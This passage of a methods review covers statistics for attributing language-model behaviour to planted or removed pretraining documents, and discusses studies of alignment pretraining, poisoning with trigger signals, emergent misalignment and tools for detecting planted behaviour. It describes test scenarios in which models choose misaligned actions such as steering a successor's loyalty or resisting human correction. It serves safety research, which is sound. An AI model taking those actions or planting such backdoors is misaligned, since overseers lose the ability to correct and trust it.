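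Researchers can estimate the variance of the difference within a pair, 2σ²(1 − ρ), directly from several null pairs, without estimating σ and ρ separately. This works if the null pairs separate at the same point as the treated ones. The spread of the differences across several treated pairs gives the same information and also includes any variation in the effect itself.

### Stable and unstable gains from one intervention

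Two recent studies of pre-pretraining show how much a conclusion can depend on the setup. Pre-pretraining means training a model briefly on artificial sequences before it trains on ordinary text. Many of these sequences are nested or interleaved pairs of brackets, written as numbers. This amounts to inserting a large set of documents at the start of the treated run. From one run, Hu and colleagues reported that pre-pretraining let a one-billion-parameter model reach the same performance with 33% fewer tokens.

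Yamaguchi and colleagues gave their treated models 500 updates on bracket sequences, about a billion tokens, and then trained both models on 21 billion tokens of ordinary text. They used three seeds for the three-billion-parameter model on a corpus called Marin:

| Seed | Control | Gain on ten benchmarks | Gain on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 54.0 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 54.5 | +1.7 | +0.9 |

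The benchmark gain varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 points, compared with 0.25 for the controls. The scores of the treated and control runs had a correlation of about 0.9. This is weak evidence about ρ, and so about the benefit of matching seeds, because three unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation that far from zero about a quarter of the time. The same models' BLiMP results were inconclusive.

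The extra training does not seem to explain the benchmark gain. When the researchers replaced the brackets with 500 updates on additional ordinary text as a placebo, the models stayed close to the controls at every size. However, they repeated only one of their 12 combinations, the one with the largest gain at that model size. On another corpus, based on the Olmo 3 data, a single pair showed no gain. The three seeds show that the gain on Marin is repeatable, but they don't show how much effects vary on the other corpora.

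Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, obtained much less consistent results with smaller models. They combined four artificial languages, six natural languages and two tokenisers into 48 setups and ran each with three seeds. They measured how many tokens sooner the treated model reached the control's validation loss. For their smallest models, the treated run did better than the control at all three seeds in 20 setups, worse at all three in 6, and better or worse depending on the seed in the other 22.

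If pre-pretraining had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, all three seeds would agree in about 12 setups, with six gains and six losses. The 20 consistent gains suggest a real benefit in some setups. These gains aren't independent, because the same control runs appear to have been used for all four artificial languages, so a control run that did badly by chance would have made four setups look good. The most convincing result is for one artificial language with one tokeniser, where the treated run did better at every seed in all six natural languages (18 of 18 comparisons).

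Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Riazhskykh and colleagues trained on about 655 million tokens in batches of 32 sequences, while Yamaguchi and colleagues trained on 32 times as many tokens in batches of 512 longer sequences. Large batches average out more of the randomness in each update, which Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest is one reason their gains were stable.

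The choice of outcome measure may matter as well. Near the end of training, the loss falls slowly, so a tiny difference in loss corresponds to many tokens. If the loss falls by 0.01 over the last 50 million tokens, a chance difference of 0.01 between two runs converts to a difference of 50 million tokens, nearly 8% of the whole training budget. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the runs' losses at a fixed number of tokens.

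### How many runs to train

To plan a study, researchers choose the smallest effect they need to detect, δ, and the power they want. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of pairs is approximately

n = 2σ²(1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.842)² / δ².

This has the same form as the formula for document pairs, with 1.96 in place of 1.645 because the test is two-sided. Take the refusal figure of σ = 3.44 points and suppose that a 5-point change would matter. At ρ = 0,

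n = 2 × 3.44² × 7.85 / 5² ≈ 7.4,

or 8 runs per condition. This normal formula treats σ as known. If researchers have to estimate it from the same runs, they need a t-test, which demands stronger evidence when there are few runs, and the number rises to 9 per condition.

That assumes a test that treats all 18 runs as independent. A test on differences within pairs needs 10 pairs at ρ = 0, because a handful of differences gives a less certain estimate of the variance than 18 separate scores. If ρ is higher, the subtraction more than makes up for this:

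| Correlation ρ | Noise in one pair (95% range) | Pairs by the normal formula | Pairs for a paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±9.5 points | 8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | ±6.7 points | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | ±3.0 points | 1 | 4 |

The normal formula fails in the last row, where ρ = 0.9. It gives one pair as enough, but researchers could not know from a single pair that ρ was 0.9.

Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many runs. Detecting a 2-point change in refusals at ρ = 0 would take 47 runs per condition. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,600 GPU-hours at the rate given earlier, so even the 18 runs of the 5-point study would take nearly 29,000 GPU-hours.

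One way to save compute is to use released runs as extra controls. With n_T treated and n_C control runs and no correlation between them, the variance of the difference is

σ² × (1/n_T + 1/n_C).

If ten suitable control runs already exist, the study needs 6 new treated runs under the normal formula, instead of 8 treated and 8 control runs. Even with unlimited controls it would need 4, because the treated runs vary too. Researchers can also plant more documents. If this doubles the effect, the study needs about a quarter as many runs, but it then measures the effect of a larger dose. They can also choose a less variable outcome, as long as it still measures the behaviour they care about.

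Researchers should fix the number of runs in advance. If they train one pair at a time and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, the false-positive rate will exceed 5%. Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the data, but researchers have to choose the stopping rule before they see the results.

### Counting prompts as replicates

In the example of the apologetic model, using the 5,000 prompts as the sample size is pseudoreplication, which means treating measurements of one model as separate trials of the treatment.

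Suppose the planted documents have no effect on refusals, both models would refuse about half the prompts on average over seeds, and σ = 3.44 with ρ = 0. A standard test on 500 prompts, each asked once, would then find a significant difference about 29% of the time instead of 5%. This false positive rate rises to 69% with 5,000 prompts and 90% with 50,000, because more prompts make the test better at detecting chance differences between the two models.

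Comparing runs at several checkpoints can lead to the same mistake. Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain stable if its average over six checkpoints is larger than its standard deviation over them. This guards against a final checkpoint that scores well by chance. But if one run drifted to a higher score early on, it will score higher at all six checkpoints, so they don't count as six independent trials.

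Their 12 combinations of size and corpus are better replicates, since each has its own treated and control run. The ten-benchmark average rose in 11 of the 12. If each result were a fair coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. BLiMP rose in 9 of 12, for which the corresponding figure is about 15%. Replicating across settings supports a claim that the intervention tends to help, but it cannot establish the effect in any one setting.

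Similarly, if researchers post-train both models in one pair five times with different seeds, they learn how much post-training varies. But they still have only one treated and one control pretraining run, and the documents differed only in pretraining.

### Testing with few pairs

Banaei and colleagues tested their document pairs by randomly flipping the signs of the score differences, which avoids assuming that scores are normally distributed. The same test works for pairs of runs if a coin toss decides which run in each pair receives the documents. With only a few pairs, researchers can try every combination of signs and count how many give an average difference at least as far from zero as the observed one.

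With n pairs there are 2ⁿ combinations, and at least two are as extreme as the real result if all the differences agree in sign, because reversing every sign gives an average of the same size. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

p = 2/2ⁿ.

With five pairs, the minimum p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, so the test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however large and consistent the effect. With six pairs, the minimum is 0.031, which requires all six differences to have the same sign. With eight pairs, it is 0.008, so the result can still be significant if one pair shows a small difference in the wrong direction.

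For the three gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, a sign-flip test gives p = 0.25, while a t-test gives about 0.001. The t-test's p-value is so much smaller because the test assumes a normal distribution and estimates the noise from the spread of the three gains, which is small. Another three seeds might have given a wider spread. A reader who already knows that this benchmark average varies little between runs has good reason to believe the t-test, but the three pairs alone provide little support for its assumption.

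Unpaired runs also have a smallest possible p-value, but it falls faster as runs are added. In the test by Yu and colleagues, the lowest of five scores for one corpus was above the highest of five for the other. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

The limit is no obstacle for retention, where each pair of documents is a trial and 13 were enough to detect an average effect.

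### The multi-bootstrap

When an experiment uses several runs and a limited number of test questions, both add uncertainty to the result. Sellam and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, propose the multi-bootstrap, a method that accounts for both. They developed it for 25 versions of BERT trained with different initial weights and data orders. BERT is an earlier type of language model that fills in missing words.

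For a paired experiment, it works as follows:

1. Make a table for each condition, with a row for each seed and a column for each test question.
2. Draw seeds at random with replacement until there are as many as before, so some appear twice and others are missing. Use the same draw for both conditions, which preserves any correlation within pairs.
3. Draw test questions in the same way, again with one draw for both conditions.
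4. Calculate the average difference between the conditions on the drawn seeds and questions.
5. Repeat this many times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty from both sources.

If the seeds in the two conditions are meant to be unrelated, researchers draw them separately for each condition. They can also add a further stage of training, such as several fine-tuning runs from each pretrained model.

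Sellam and colleagues illustrated the multi-bootstrap with a paired case on gender bias. They measured how counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training text with the gendered words swapped, affects bias in systems that work out which person a pronoun refers to. They report that the multi-bootstrap let them measure effects that a single checkpoint might not reveal. The case is similar to the pronoun experiments on Pythia and OLMo 2.

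Resampling cannot make up for too few runs. With one seed per condition, every draw contains the same seed, so the result reflects only the choice of questions. With very few seeds, resampling still underestimates the uncertainty. For example, if three seeds give gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7, every resampled average falls between 1.7 and 1.9, and an interval based on seeds alone would cover only that range. A t-based 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.1. Researchers with fewer than about ten seeds should report both intervals and the score of every run.

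### When the runs show no difference

A nonsignificant result does not show that the documents had no effect, because a study with few runs could miss a large effect. Speck and Shepard helpfully stated the smallest difference they could have detected with eight seeds. Researchers who want to claim that documents are harmless can go further with an equivalence test.

To test whether an effect is negligible, researchers choose a margin Δ, the largest change that would not matter in practice. They then run two tests, one of whether the effect is above −Δ and one of whether it is below +Δ. If both are significant at the 5% level, they can conclude that the effect lies within the margin. Equivalently, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect falls entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

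If the true effect is zero, the number of pairs for 80% power is approximately

n = 2σ²(1 − ρ) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ².

At σ = 3.44 and ρ = 0, a margin of 5 points requires 9 runs per condition, about as many as detecting a 5-point effect requires. A margin of 3 points requires 23. The t correction would raise both numbers slightly.

On Marin, the three BLiMP effects of −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 average 0.23 points, with a 90% interval from −0.8 to +1.3. These results support the claim that bracket training changed the grammar score by less than 1.3 points in either direction, but not that it left the score unchanged. That claim would be stronger if the researchers had chosen the margin in advance, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to include the interval.

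### What a study with one pair can claim

Researchers can use a single pair of runs to answer questions about retention. A single pair can also show that the two trained models differ, which is useful to someone choosing between them. But to attribute a change in general behaviour to the documents, researchers need an estimate of run-to-run variation from outside the pair.

Such an estimate can come from released seeds, as long as the models, training length and outcome are similar. The five-seed runs by Yu and colleagues show how this works. From those ten runs, σ for the Core score is about 0.37 points. Two single runs then have to differ by about

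2.31 × 0.37 × √2 ≈ 1.2 points

to be significant at the 5% level, where 2.31 replaces 1.96 because σ is an estimate. In their main comparison, with one 400-million-parameter run for each cleaning method, the new tool's corpus scored 15.3 and UltraX's 13.9. That 1.4-point gap passes. The strongest competitor at this size, a set of hand-written filters, scored 14.7. Its gap of 0.7 points does not pass, so the single runs leave open which of the two methods is better.

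For models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the new tool led the strongest competitor by about 1.2 points, again with one run each. The researchers measured σ only at the smallest size, so we don't know how much of those leads was due to chance. They had also chosen the final version of their tool because it scored highest of several candidates at 1.4 billion parameters, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. Retraining the chosen version and its main competitor with new seeds would remove this advantage.

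The same problem arises when researchers examine many behaviours in one pair and report the one that changed most. If 20 unrelated outcomes each have a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one will appear significant 64% of the time. Naming one main outcome before training prevents this, and the other results can suggest what to test next.

Drift could hardly explain a treated model refusing 30 points less often than its control. If the model refuses only 4 points less often, the researchers can report that difference with the range of ±9.5 points, but they cannot tell whether the documents raised refusals, lowered them or had no effect.

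## Attributing safety-related behaviour to planted or removed documents

Researchers have begun to test whether pretraining text affects how safely a finished assistant behaves. This requires repeated runs, but most of the models are too expensive to train more than once. Three studies still offer some evidence. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the text about AI systems. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short moral comments into a tenth of the documents. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) trained six copies of one model on different text just before post-training.

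| | Tice and colleagues | Minder and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest models in the main experiment | 6.9 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
| What took the place of the changed text | More web text for removals, nothing for additions | Empty space | Other kinds of text |
| Pretraining runs per condition | 1 | 1 at each model size | 1, post-trained three times |
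| Post-training | Identical | Identical | Identical |
| Average capability | Down 1 to 4 points | Broadly similar | Down 0.9 points with safety text |
| What the error bars cover | Eight prompt formats | Test prompts | Post-training seeds |

None of the error bars include variation between pretraining runs. Readers can still ask how large the run-to-run standard deviation σ would have to be for chance to explain a result. A difference of D points between two independent runs is significant at the 5% level only if

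σ < D / (1.96 × √2) ≈ D / 2.8.

A 36-point difference passes if σ is no more than 13 points, while a 6-point difference passes only if σ is below 2.2 points. In the 150-model study, σ was 3.44 for refusals of adversarial prompts, but it may be higher or lower for other tests.

### Four models with different text about AI

The web contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model trained on this text comes to expect such behaviour from an AI assistant, and then behaves that way when told that it is one. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. To test it, they compared four models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of mid-training data, at a cost of about 20,000 GPU-hours per run:

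- The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary data.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most text about AI, or 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the mid-training data. The researchers filled the gap by sampling again from the remaining documents.
- The misalignment-upsampled model trained on the ordinary data plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems choose a harmful action.
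- The alignment-upsampled model trained on the ordinary data plus the same amount of synthetic text in which AI systems choose the safe action.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts and the other 1,503 on a textbook. They wrote synthetic documents only for the article questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

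| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment-upsampled | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment-upsampled | 9% | 6% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two upsampled models. Their synthetic documents cover similar scenarios in similar amounts and differ mainly in what the AI systems choose and why, so each set serves as placebo text for the other. The two models differ by 42 points on article questions and 34 on textbook questions. Chance could explain even the smaller gap only if σ were above 12 points.

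The evidence that harmful examples make a model more misaligned is much weaker. The increase from 45% to 51% could easily be chance, and it did not appear on the textbook questions. Choosing at random would give a score of 50%, so a score of 51% might mean that the model tends to choose misaligned actions in some situations, or that it has no consistent tendency. The 50% baseline also strengthens the result for the alignment-upsampled model, because if training had merely made that model worse at understanding the questions, its score would have moved towards 50% instead of falling to 9%.

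Filtering lowered the score by 14 and 18 points, which is probably too much to be chance. The cause is less clear, because the blocklist removed neutral and favourable text about AI along with the warnings. Removing the same amount of text about another technology would have shown how much a model changes when it loses a technical subject and trains on more repeated text.

### What survived post-training

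Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs of answers. After this training, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the alignment-upsampled model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the unfiltered model 34%. Without that prompt, the alignment-upsampled model chose it 13.2% of the time, slightly more often than before post-training. The researchers attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concern misuse and toxic requests, not deception or power-seeking.

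The misalignment-upsampled model ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, with or without the prompt. The researchers suggest that a model with more exposure to bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Drift could also explain the result, since each condition had one run and the upsampled runs also used a new data order.

They also tested whether the synthetic documents had to be there from the start. One variant took the unfiltered model's pretraining checkpoint and added 500 million synthetic tokens during mid-training. Another trained the finished base model on a further billion tokens, half of them synthetic and half repeated from mid-training. Before post-training, these late additions changed behaviour more than adding documents throughout did. After post-training, the alignment-upsampled model scored 13.2% with documents throughout and 15.2% with the extra billion tokens.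 One run of each is too few to establish a 2-point difference, so adding documents throughout had no clear advantage over adding about a tenth as much synthetic text late. Misaligned documents added late, unlike those added throughout, left the model more misaligned after post-training.

The late variants are practical to repeat. At the average rate of the full runs, a billion tokens takes about 36 GPU-hours, so ten repeats of the last variant would take less than 2% of the compute of one full run, excluding post-training. These repeats would measure only the variation from the late stage. A control branch trained on a billion ordinary tokens would also help, because the unfiltered model had no extra training at that point.

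Average accuracy on seven capability benchmarks was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one, 45% with alignment documents throughout, and 47% for both late variants. Tice and colleagues describe the losses as minor. They lacked the resources to measure variation across seeds, but elsewhere such averages had a standard deviation of about 0.25 to 0.4 points, so a 4-point drop is probably real. The drop was also uneven across benchmarks. With alignment documents throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on ARC-Easy and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%. The late variants kept most of their ARC-Easy accuracy but lost 6 points on MMLU.

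### How to read the alignment results

Tice and colleagues conclude that models learn from their training data how AIs are expected to behave, and then behave that way. They also conclude that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones, and they recommend that developers consider alignment when choosing pretraining data.

People who discussed the study objected that the model had nearly trained on the answers, because about 2,800 documents showed the preferred choice for each article question. The textbook questions partly answer this objection, since no synthetic documents matched them and misaligned choices still fell from 40% to 6%. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, and both offer a choice between a safe action and a tempting one. The result therefore extends to new scenarios, but other kinds of test might give different results.

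Another objection was that the documents' content might matter more than their timing. The late variants support this. Some readers also worried that filtering removes context a model needs. A model never trained on discussions of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores its work) might try it less often, but if it learned to do so anyway, it would have little basis for recognising it as misconduct. Tice and colleagues report that adding aligned documents worked without filtering, so developers could skip filtering and avoid this risk.

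The most basic objection is that the test measures whether a model chooses the safe option in a short scenario, which is much easier than behaving safely with real opportunities to gain power. A capable system might also have reasons to seek power whatever its training data said about AI. The researchers acknowledge that their models are too weak for realistic tests of this behaviour.

They defend using single runs partly by citing evidence, including the PolyPythias work, that language model training is stable across seeds. In that work, though, accuracy was much more stable than the measures of gender bias, and misalignment scores may behave more like the bias measures.

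The alignment documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly unsafe data makes a model misbehave much more broadly. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), all four of Tice and colleagues' models showed it after such fine-tuning, including the one with the lowest misalignment beforehand. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a small artificial world to vary the pretraining mixture systematically. The share of misaligned data in pretraining had little effect on how widely misalignment spread from easy tasks, but for tasks harder to learn, the spread seemed to depend on earlier exposure to misaligned examples.

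### Removing knowledge and removing harmful text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) is a removal study with a narrower target. Tice and colleagues cite it as evidence that thorough filtering can leave a model ignorant of chosen technical topics. They also started their unfiltered model from one of the study's checkpoints.

Missing knowledge is easier to attribute to removed documents than a change in values is. Researchers can test the model on the removed topics and on neighbouring ones. If it does much worse only on the removed topics, general weakness is an unlikely explanation. This test is harder to apply to a trait such as honesty, because the relevant documents are harder to define and there is no obvious set of neighbouring questions.

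Minder and colleagues trained a filtered model, using a classifier that marked documents containing 5.5% of the training tokens as harmful. To keep the batches identical, they left these documents in the data but ignored the loss on them, so the filtered model learned from less text than the control. They did not train a comparison model that ignored the loss on the same amount of random text.

The filtered model did not show the improvements on moral dilemmas that the inserted comments later produced. But when the researchers had a stronger model recheck 975 documents with the classifier's highest harm rating, it confirmed the rating for only 2.7% and judged 61% to be benign. Typical errors included source code, spam and safety data sheets. Since much of the removed text was harmless, the result is weak evidence of what a precise filter would achieve.

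### Moral comments throughout pretraining

Minder and colleagues mainly aimed to give a model a consistent character, or persona, during pretraining. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and individual rights. A language model then used these articles to write first-person comments on 51.4 million documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training mix.

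The insertion method avoids the packing problem by giving each selected document its own 2,048-token sequence, with 128 tokens reserved for a comment. In the control run, the reserved space is padding, which does not affect the loss. In the treated run, the model cannot use a comment as context when predicting the text after it, and that text keeps the position numbers it would have had without the comment. The comments therefore displace no ordinary text and do not change the context in which the model predicts the rest of the document. This wastes computation, because about half of an average sequence of this kind is empty.

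The researchers trained a model with comments from the start, one with comments only in the final stage, one with both, and a control with none. They post-trained all the models identically, then tested them on moral dilemmas in which an AI system could take a risky action and on 678 four-option questions about which action follows the constitution. The table compares the three-billion-parameter control with the model that had comments from the start.

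| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution questions, control | 49.3% | 55.2% |
| Constitution questions, with comments | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| Reduction in risky choices with comments | 2.8 points | 18.2 points |

Giving both models the same post-training made the difference between them much larger, because the post-training was designed to bring out the persona. The language model that had written the comments also wrote the example answers, using the same constitution. When the researchers used the original answers to the same prompts, the advantage on the dilemmas appeared only weakly, if at all. Using the same post-training makes a comparison fair, but the size of the effect still depends on which post-training researchers choose.

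The 18-point effect would be significant if σ were below about 6.6 points. Both models with comments from the start did well on the dilemmas, while the control and the late-comment model did not. This is weaker replication than it seems, because the two models in each pair share one pretraining run up to the final stage. A chance difference between the two runs would therefore produce the same pattern. The filtered model provides one further control run.

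For models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the improvement on the dilemmas was only about 2 points. Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with scale. Their conclusion compares two pairs of runs, so it is subject to noise from all four, and the increase would be significant only if σ were below about 4 points. Even then, the increase could not be attributed to model size or token count separately, because both changed.

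The length of the final stage also complicates the comparison between early and late comments. Each commented document takes up a whole sequence, so fitting all of them into that stage lengthened it from about 25,000 updates to nearly 73,000. The late model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) at least as well as the early one but did much worse on the dilemmas. Some of that gap may come from the longer final stage.

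In placebo comparisons, smaller models trained with summaries or third-person comments instead of first-person comments scored close to the control on the constitution questions. Extra synthetic text alone therefore does not seem to explain the improvement, although each version had only one run.

Another test is more convincing because chance is very unlikely to have produced its result. The assistants normally cite articles of the constitution. The researchers removed all post-training examples that cited a particular article, then checked whether the assistant still cited it. The control never did, because it had never trained on the article. The model with comments did so for four of the five articles tested, at 21% of its usual rate on average. This shows that the model retained specific material from pretraining and used it as an assistant, which one pair of runs is enough to establish.

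General capabilities stayed broadly similar. The late-comment models were slightly weaker at the larger size, though the researchers say this could be random variation. Although results improved on average, the control made the fewest risky choices in one category of dilemmas, about whether an AI system accepts human correction, so this safety-related behaviour may have worsened.

### Six endings to the same pretraining run

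Lu and colleagues tested whether models that look alike after supervised fine-tuning can respond differently to further training. They started six branches from a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. Each branch trained on 500 million tokens of one kind of text: ordinary web pages, differently filtered web pages, discussions of AI norms, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational material. The safety text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

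All six branches then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included safety examples. Afterwards, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch refused 88.2%. Preference optimisation for helpfulness then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch, a difference of 8.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.9 over three seeds. The researchers call this hidden difference a pretraining imprint.

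The same thing happened when they used reinforcement learning to teach the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned the task about equally well, with accuracies of 59.4% and 58.7%, but the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by 6.1.

The three seeds varied the fine-tuning, the preference optimisation and the evaluation. Each 500-million-token branch was trained only once, so the standard deviation of 0.9 excludes any chance differences from that training. Several related runs make chance a less likely explanation. The safety branch's refusal rate still fell less than the web branch's when the researchers used each safety document only once, reduced the text to 50 million tokens, or started from a Pythia model, where the difference was 14.8 points.

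The researchers also trained branches on safety text and filtered web text in both orders. Refusal fell by an average of about 21 points in the branch trained on safety text last, compared with 36 in the branch trained on it first. Both branches used the same documents, so the order mattered, at least in this pair.

The synthetic educational text contained no special safety material, yet after preference optimisation that branch's refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety branch's. The educational text may have increased refusals, or the branch may have drifted towards more refusals by chance. Repeating all six branches with new data orders would help to decide between these explanations.

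The claim that the branches matched after supervised fine-tuning is also uncertain. No branch differed significantly from the safety branch, but with three seeds the tests could easily have missed a difference. A test across all six branches gave F = 3.3 (p ≈ 0.04), so they were probably not all alike. This matters little for the main result, because the safety branch started slightly below the web branch and ended above it. The capability match is only partly informative, because all the models scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

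The safety branch scored 0.9 points lower on four capability benchmarks and refused more harmless requests. A classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse without clearly improving the model's ability to tell which requests are dangerous.

The effect also shrank in later branches. The safety branch that started after 49 billion tokens had an advantage of about 9 points, compared with 3 points for the one that started after 504 billion and 0.5 points for the one that started after 4 trillion. The 3-point advantage had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so it is compatible with no effect. Researchers who find an effect in an early checkpoint therefore cannot assume that the same amount of text would affect a fully trained model.

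### Poisoning experiments

In a poisoning experiment, researchers plant documents intended to make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a particular signal. They need to test both the treated and control models, with and without the signal. If R is the rate of the planted behaviour, its effect is

[R(treated, signal) − R(treated, no signal)] − [R(control, signal) − R(control, no signal)].

The second bracket removes any change that the signal would cause in an ordinary model. If the control almost never shows the behaviour and the treated model nearly always does when the signal is present, one pair of runs can be enough to show that the planted documents produced the behaviour.

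Finding the smallest effective dose takes repeated runs, because a borderline dose may work in one run and fail in the next. Even if a dose works in three out of three runs, the 95% lower limit for its success rate is only 37%, so it could still fail more often than it works.

### The control run as a known negative

Researchers are developing tools to find planted or hidden behaviour in a finished model. One approach, model diffing, compares the internal workings of two related models. To test such a tool, researchers need models for which they already know the right answer, and Tice and colleagues offer their suite for this purpose. Only the treated run's data contain the planted documents, so a tool that reports the planted material in both the treated run and the control is responding to something other than those documents.

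One control gives only a rough check on false alarms. If a tool raises none on n independent control models, the 95% upper limit for its false-alarm rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a tool raises no false alarms on independently trained models that never saw the planted documents, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is 95% after testing one model, 26% after ten and about 5% after 59. Released models with different seeds can serve as extra negatives if their training data also lack the planted documents. If the tool compares two models, researchers should also test it on pairs in which neither model saw those documents.

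The control model lacks the planted documents but may still learn the behaviour from the rest of its corpus. Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model had no synthetic documents about misaligned AI, but it trained on ordinary web text about the subject and chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. A tool that flagged misaligned tendencies in this model might be correct. Their filtered model is a better negative control, but a blocklist can miss relevant text that doesn't use the listed words.

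A control can also contain material planted for another experiment. Minder and colleagues spread 60,000 documents for studies of poisoning and belief over a trillion-token data stream. They later dropped those studies but left the documents in, and trained their models on the first half of the stream. Their control has no moral comments, but it is not a known negative for the leftover documents, so if a tool found traces of them, it would be wrong to count this as a false alarm. Researchers who use a released control should check everything its developers planted, as well as the documents in their own experiment.

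The treated model is similarly limited as a known positive, because training on documents that describe a behaviour does not guarantee that the model adopts it. After post-training, the misalignment-upsampled model was less misaligned than the unfiltered one, so a tool that found no unusual misalignment in it could be correct. Researchers can count such a result as a miss only after a separate behavioural test has shown that the model has the planted behaviour.
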